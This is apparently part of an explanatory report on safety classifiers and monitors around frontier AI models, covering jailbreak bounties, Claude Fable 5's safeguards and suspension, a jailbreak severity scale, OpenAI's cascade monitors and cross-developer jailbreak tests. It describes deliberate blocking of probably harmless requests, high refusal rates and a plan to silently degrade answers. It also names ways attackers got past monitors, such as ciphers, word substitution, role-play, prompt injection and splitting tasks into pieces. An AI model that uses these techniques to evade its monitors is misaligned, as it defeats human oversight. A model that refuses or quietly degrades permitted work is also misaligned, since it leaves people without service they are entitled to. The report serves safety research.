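The bounty system refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues trained the classifiers from a smaller model, greatly expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. This version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions and used as monitors instead, all refused more traffic and used more computation than the new classifiers.

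Anthropic notes that the 0.38-point rise in refusals was not statistically significant. The true increase is therefore uncertain but not necessarily zero, and 0.38 points would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. The drop from 44% also overstates the improvement, because the new system covered fewer subjects. Under the bounty's broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.74%, still a 25-fold reduction.

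An extra 23.7% is a lot of computation for a company that serves millions of people. Anthropic's later cascades and probes mainly addressed this overhead.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried. The 339 who succeeded on at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total.

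The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. Another attack was borderline because the participant had to give the model parts of one answer and rework the attack for several questions. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000.

Attackers found no universal jailbreak of the bounty system, but this does not show that it was safer than the demonstration system. If they found universal jailbreaks at the demonstration's rate of one in 3,700 hours, they would find none in the bounty's 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The two events also used different questions and grading.

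The winners' most successful strategies included using ciphers to get past the output classifier and substituting harmless words for dangerous ones, much as in the paint-mixing guide. Both exploit a monitor that reads the answer without the request, and their success was early public evidence of the gap that Anthropic later tried to close with its exchange classifier. Role-play and prompt injection also worked.

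The demonstration made the attackers' job easier in two ways. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly set them off and train the classifiers on the new attacks.

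### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use because it is so good at hacking. The two differ mostly in how they are monitored. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5 has new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models also describes a classifier for work on frontier AI development.

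When one of these classifiers flags an exchange in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app tells the user. Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default, but they can turn on the same fallback.

With the fallback, a wrong flag does much less harm. A customer with a harmless question still gets an answer, though from a slightly worse assistant, so the developer can flag a lot more. Anthropic did this for Fable 5. It deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin", and it made this band much wider than for any earlier model.

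At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That could be as many as 50,000 per million sessions, far above the 500 flags per million queries in Anthropic's earlier shadow deployment, though a session can contain many queries. Some harmless questions triggered them by mistake. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch led to a downgrade to Opus 4.8. The same question soon worked normally.

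The article also reports that Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5's answers on frontier AI development worse without telling the user. Critics objected that they would never know whether they were getting the model they had paid for, since hiding a block from attackers also hides it from honest users. Anthropic switched to a visible fallback within about a day.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, described harmless uses in more detail, and then retrained it. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or use it to study for a biology exam, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier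 still generally triggers on harmful content, but it gives no detection rate, so it is hard to tell whether the change reduced safety.

### How well Fable 5 resisted attack

The cybersecurity safeguards follow the design of Anthropic's earlier production system, a probe backed by a trained classifier. Anthropic reports that several groups attacked these safeguards before or around the launch.

| Attacker | Effort | Result |
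|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, an outside tester | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | Exploited a Firefox vulnerability, but found no universal jailbreak |
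| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |

The bounties' conditions make their results less impressive. Participants couldn't connect their own software directly to the model, so they couldn't fully automate their attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The public bounty also used Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5, because Anthropic limited access to Fable 5.

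The automated attacker could rewind and, like a real attacker, split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its usual safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. This is good evidence that the new classifiers made a large difference, at least against this attacker.

The institute's result is the most worrying because it took so little time. Its red-teamers had not reliably completed long tasks from start to finish when Fable 5 launched, but they were still trying. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand only "several days of continuous attack" by top experts, and planned to fix any weaknesses they found.

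### Why Anthropic withdrew the model and brought it back

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government gave no details of its security concern in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

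The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method bypassed the safeguards, but it found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit, so an attacker would have gained nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5.

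Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. But it names the models it tried, and it reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and also considered them very strong.

In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the bypass as a request for defensive work on code. This is hard for every kind of monitor to judge, because a program's owner and an attacker can send the same request and use the same list of flaws.

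Reading both sides doesn't resolve this, and Anthropic's policy adds another difficulty. In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5 should always refuse prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. It should also refuse high-risk work that professionals do with permission, such as breaking into a client's network, until Anthropic can better check who is asking. Low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, is acceptable in principle, but the safety margin blocks much of it. Ordinary debugging should go through.

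Finding a flaw that no other widely available model can find counts as high-risk, so the same kind of answer can be acceptable or forbidden depending on what other companies' models can do at the time. Even a careful reader couldn't tell which it is from the conversation alone.

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

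Withdrawing a model can also hurt security. Scientific American gives the example of Mozilla, which used the earlier Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and later fixed them.

### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

Nobody had an agreed way of judging how dangerous the Amazon technique was. Anthropic has since drafted one with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. As Anthropic describes it, reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

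- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique

The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if a narrow technique exposes a severe flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

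Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, even though the model's answer would be the same, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

This is clearly better than attack success rates, which count a useless answer and a very harmful one equally if both pass the grader. But the first axis alone can decide the result, and it takes a lot of work to measure. Anthropic and its partners spent about two weeks reviewing the Amazon report and comparing Fable 5 with at least eight other models, which is too long for a government that has to decide the same evening.

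If Anthropic's findings are right, the Amazon technique would presumably rate CJS-0. Governments may be wary of a scale that gives its lowest rating to the incident that prompted it, when the company involved helped write the scale. Still, it would be odd to treat a jailbreak as an emergency if it only gets an attacker what cheaper models readily provide.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI also uses a cascade. The security company NeuralTrust summarises how it works for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's main model of summer 2026. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about cybersecurity or biology. If it is, a "safety reasoner", a model trained to apply a written policy, decides whether the response breaks that policy and blocks it if so.

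Two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, also have classifiers that read the model's activations as it writes. If these detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to continue. With streaming monitors, one false alarm ends a harmless answer for good. Here it only makes the user wait briefly, so OpenAI can make the activation classifiers more sensitive.

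The two companies have ended up with similar parts. Both now combine internal signals with a language model that takes a closer look.

OpenAI also attacks its own safeguards. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It continues the search while the model is in use, and tries to reproduce and fix any jailbreak that people report.

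Even so, outside experts kept getting past the safeguards. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, according to Penligent, another security company. Some took only hours to develop, and they didn't seem to make the model any worse at hacking, so the jailbreak tax was apparently small or zero.

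OpenAI fixed the specific attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further work to reveal similar ones. Even when it uses enormous amounts of computation, automated search evidently misses some attacks that a few skilled people can find.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real traffic and human red-teamers, and refuses fewer harmless requests. The safety improvement extends to cases where the danger comes from the wider context and no single request is openly harmful. These results concern the model's own behaviour, so they provide little evidence about the monitors around it. For the most advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI planned to rely on restricted access, first for a group of testers and then for defenders.

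### Independent tests of four developers

Companies test their own systems in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks against four models in July 2026. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, that can form more than 100 million combinations. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by experts, and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of attempts in at least one of five threat areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

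| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Google's result is poor for a company with its resources. Nearly half of the expert-guided combinations were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than three quarters were for Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues argue that Google and xAI could prevent this with methods their competitors have already publicly described and deployed. An attacker whom Claude refuses could switch to another company's model, so the weakest safeguards matter to everyone.

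Newer models don't always do better. Grok 4.5 blocked all ten biological jailbreaks that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it was at least as vulnerable as its predecessor in the other four areas.

A model that resisted all 1,000 random tries could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would be 300,000 working attacks out of 100 million combinations. More importantly, the test excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which explains how GPT-5.6 Sol could have a perfect score while the UK AI Security Institute was repeatedly breaking GPT-5.6's safeguards. The leaderboard measures resistance to off-the-shelf attacks. Resistance to a skilled attacker who keeps adjusting is better measured by how long the safeguards last.

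The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which predates its work on Fable 5, reports universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested by then. But it also reports that, of two leading models released six months apart, the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to break for biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, describes the increase as from ten minutes to seven hours.

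This protection is strongest where developers have worked hardest. Davies reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Across models, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so developers can't rely on greater capability to make a model safer and have to build strong safeguards deliberately.

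Seven hours of work is a real obstacle for an amateur, but a professional can do it in a working day. These times also depend on the attackers' experience, so testers who have broken ten systems will probably break the eleventh faster, even if its safeguards are just as good. The institute cautions that its times for Fable 5, both the first few hours and the two or so days that followed, cannot be compared with those from its other tests, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks with tools.

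### What developers disclose about each side

A developer choosing between monitors would want to know how many attacks each one stopped. Sharma and colleagues partly measured this in 2025 by testing their system with and without the output classifier. Later results mostly measure the safeguards as a single unit. Anthropic reports how often Fable 5's probe and classifier, both of which read the whole exchange, together blocked an attack. The recall (detection rate) that NeuralTrust mentions for OpenAI's monitor is also an end-to-end figure. Timm and colleagues attacked the models from outside, so their results can't show whether Gemini's weakness is in its refusals, its checks on requests or its checks on answers.

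Fable 5's system card includes results from ExploitBench, a test in which the model has to build working attacks on a browser component. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. The model received its task at the start, so if the request had been enough to trigger a flag, most flags should have come almost immediately. Many of them were apparently responses to what the model was doing. The testing company 10a Labs noticed something similar when it tried to get Opus 4.8, running with Fable's safeguards, to produce ransomware. The classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of the operation once enough pieces had appeared together.

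This fits the case for reading the answer alongside the request, but it also shows the risk of waiting, because an agent can do a lot in 27 turns. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber evaluations with the classifiers on, which suggests that the early turns were mostly preparation. Figures for each turn and each monitor would show whether that also holds for a simpler attack that takes five turns instead of hundreds.
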